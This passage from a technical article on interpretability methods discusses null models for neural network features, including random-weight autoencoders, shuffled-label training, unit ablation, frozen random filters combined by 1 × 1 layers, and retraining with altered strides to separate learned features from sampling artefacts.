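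Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or allowed its directions to move only slightly from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features but still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.

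The method also applies directly to vision models. For example, Gorton's features from InceptionV1 would be more convincing if they did clearly better than features from an autoencoder with random directions. It would also be easy to train her autoencoders on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights.

The scores may not carry over to vision. A random language model can produce describable features just by preserving its input, because a single token already has a meaning that people can name. A single pixel has no such meaning apart from its colour, so labels for colour units in the first layer may be just as easy to obtain from a random network. Curves and texture boundaries are less likely to appear by chance. The tolerance of VGG-19's texture units, for example, came from training. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the result also varies outside vision, since in earlier work on chess,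 autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

### Shuffled labels and new random starts

Another null model is a network trained on the same images with the labels randomly reassigned. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, which required memorising them. If a feature disappears in a network trained this way, it depended on the relation between images and labels.

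A feature that survives the test is not necessarily an artefact, as the first layers that Chowers and Weiss trained on random labels show. In an early layer, survival mostly means that the feature isn't specific to the task.

The best test for training residue is to retrain the network from different random weights with everything else unchanged, because leftover noise should not reappear. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the researcher has to match them across runs by their tuning curves. But a feature that reappears may still be an artefact of the stride or the photographs, since every run shares them.

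### Removing or replacing a unit

To test whether later layers use a unit, a researcher can fix its output at its average value and leave the other weights unchanged. The average is usually better than zero, because zero can also shift the next layer's inputs out of their normal range. The effect should be specific. For example, removing a high-low frequency detector should weaken the response of boundary detectors to blurred backgrounds more than removing another unit of similar strength.

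A unit may have been in use even if removing it changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how other pathways can compensate for a missing part when each is enough to produce the behaviour. In a first layer, two filters with similar stripes could compensate for each other, so it is worth removing them separately and together.

To test whether the noise in a unit's filter matters, a researcher can fit a clean Gabor filter to the weights and run the network twice, once with the Gabor filter and once with only the noise left over from the fit. If the Gabor filter preserves the later layers' responses, the noise hardly matters. If those responses depend on the noise, the noise may contain fine detail that the Gabor filter missed, or later layers may just have adjusted to it.

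### Useful filters that training never shaped

Random filters can be useful in large modern networks too. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze every filter larger than 1 × 1 at its random starting values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, this lowered the accuracy of most of their networks by only 3.21 to 8.19 points. The exception was ResNet-18, which lost 35.34 points.

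Unlike ResNet-18, the other networks have trained 1 × 1 filters after their larger ones. If there is no ReLU in between, mixing the larger filters' output maps with a 1 × 1 filter gives the same result as mixing the larger filters. With enough random filters, the 1 × 1 layer can therefore combine them into almost any filter the task requires.

To test this explanation, Gavrikov and Keuper added such a 1 × 1 layer after each larger convolution in ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18 with no filters larger than 3 × 3. They then increased the number of random filters. Each top-1 ImageNet accuracy in the table comes from one training run.

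| Version of ResNet-18d | Larger filters frozen | Larger filters trained |
|---|---|---|
| No added 1 × 1 layers | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| Added layers, same number of filters | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| Added layers, 8 times as many filters | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| Added layers, 64 times as many filters | 72.46% | 71.94% |

With 64 times as many filters, the frozen network came within 0.14 points of the original network with trained filters. On CIFAR-10, where the images are much smaller, a frozen network with 128 times as many filters scored 91.89 per cent and the ordinary one 91.60, averaged over four runs.

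As with the frozen first layers described earlier, a loss of accuracy after deleting these filters wouldn't show that training had shaped them. But the network did learn how to combine them, so the combined filters can contain learned patterns that a researcher won't find by examining single random filters. Where a 1 × 1 layer follows directly, it makes sense to examine the combined filters before dismissing the original ones as residue.

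The result is weaker for large filters like those in many first layers. When Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the gap between frozen and trained networks grew, though adding more random filters still closed it. Trained 9 × 9 filters varied mostly near the centre and contained sharp patterns, while combinations of random filters varied equally everywhere and never became as sharp. Variation concentrated near the centre of a large filter is therefore some evidence of training, at least in the small residual networks tested.

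### Retraining with a different stride

The most direct test for a sampling artefact is to change the sampling and train again. Alsallakh and colleagues did this well by retraining ResNets at 225 pixels instead of 224, which changed almost nothing except how the padding fits the strides. They also measured the average 3 × 3 patch that each layer received. At 224 pixels, the patches around the subsampling layers were lopsided in much the same way as the filters, and at 225 pixels both asymmetries disappeared. The filters alone would not have been enough to identify the cause, because a lopsided filter can also reflect the training data. Handwritten digits, for example, contain many vertical strokes.

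Changing the stride takes more care, because a smaller stride also gives the network more responses to work with. The filtered version of AlexNet proposed earlier avoids this problem, but it removes useful fine detail along with the aliasing, so a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. The researcher should check whether the particular feature disappears.

Retraining also answers a second objection, that a feature must be real if several networks contain the same kind of unit. Networks with the same sampling scheme can share its artefacts, as the three ResNets with lopsided filters did.

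Recurrence across networks is better evidence of a learned feature when the networks have different strides, because aliasing then produces a different spacing in each. A grating at 0.30 cycles per pixel appears as stripes 5 pixels apart with a stride of two, 30 pixels apart with a stride of three, and 20 pixels apart with a stride of four. A genuine detector of broad stripes should respond most strongly to the same spacing in the picture whatever the stride. If the apparent spacing instead changes with the stride in this way, the broad stripes come from the sampling.

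Networks with different strides may still share their training photographs, so a feature that recurs across them could come from lens blur or compression. At least one of the networks should therefore learn from pictures made in a different way.
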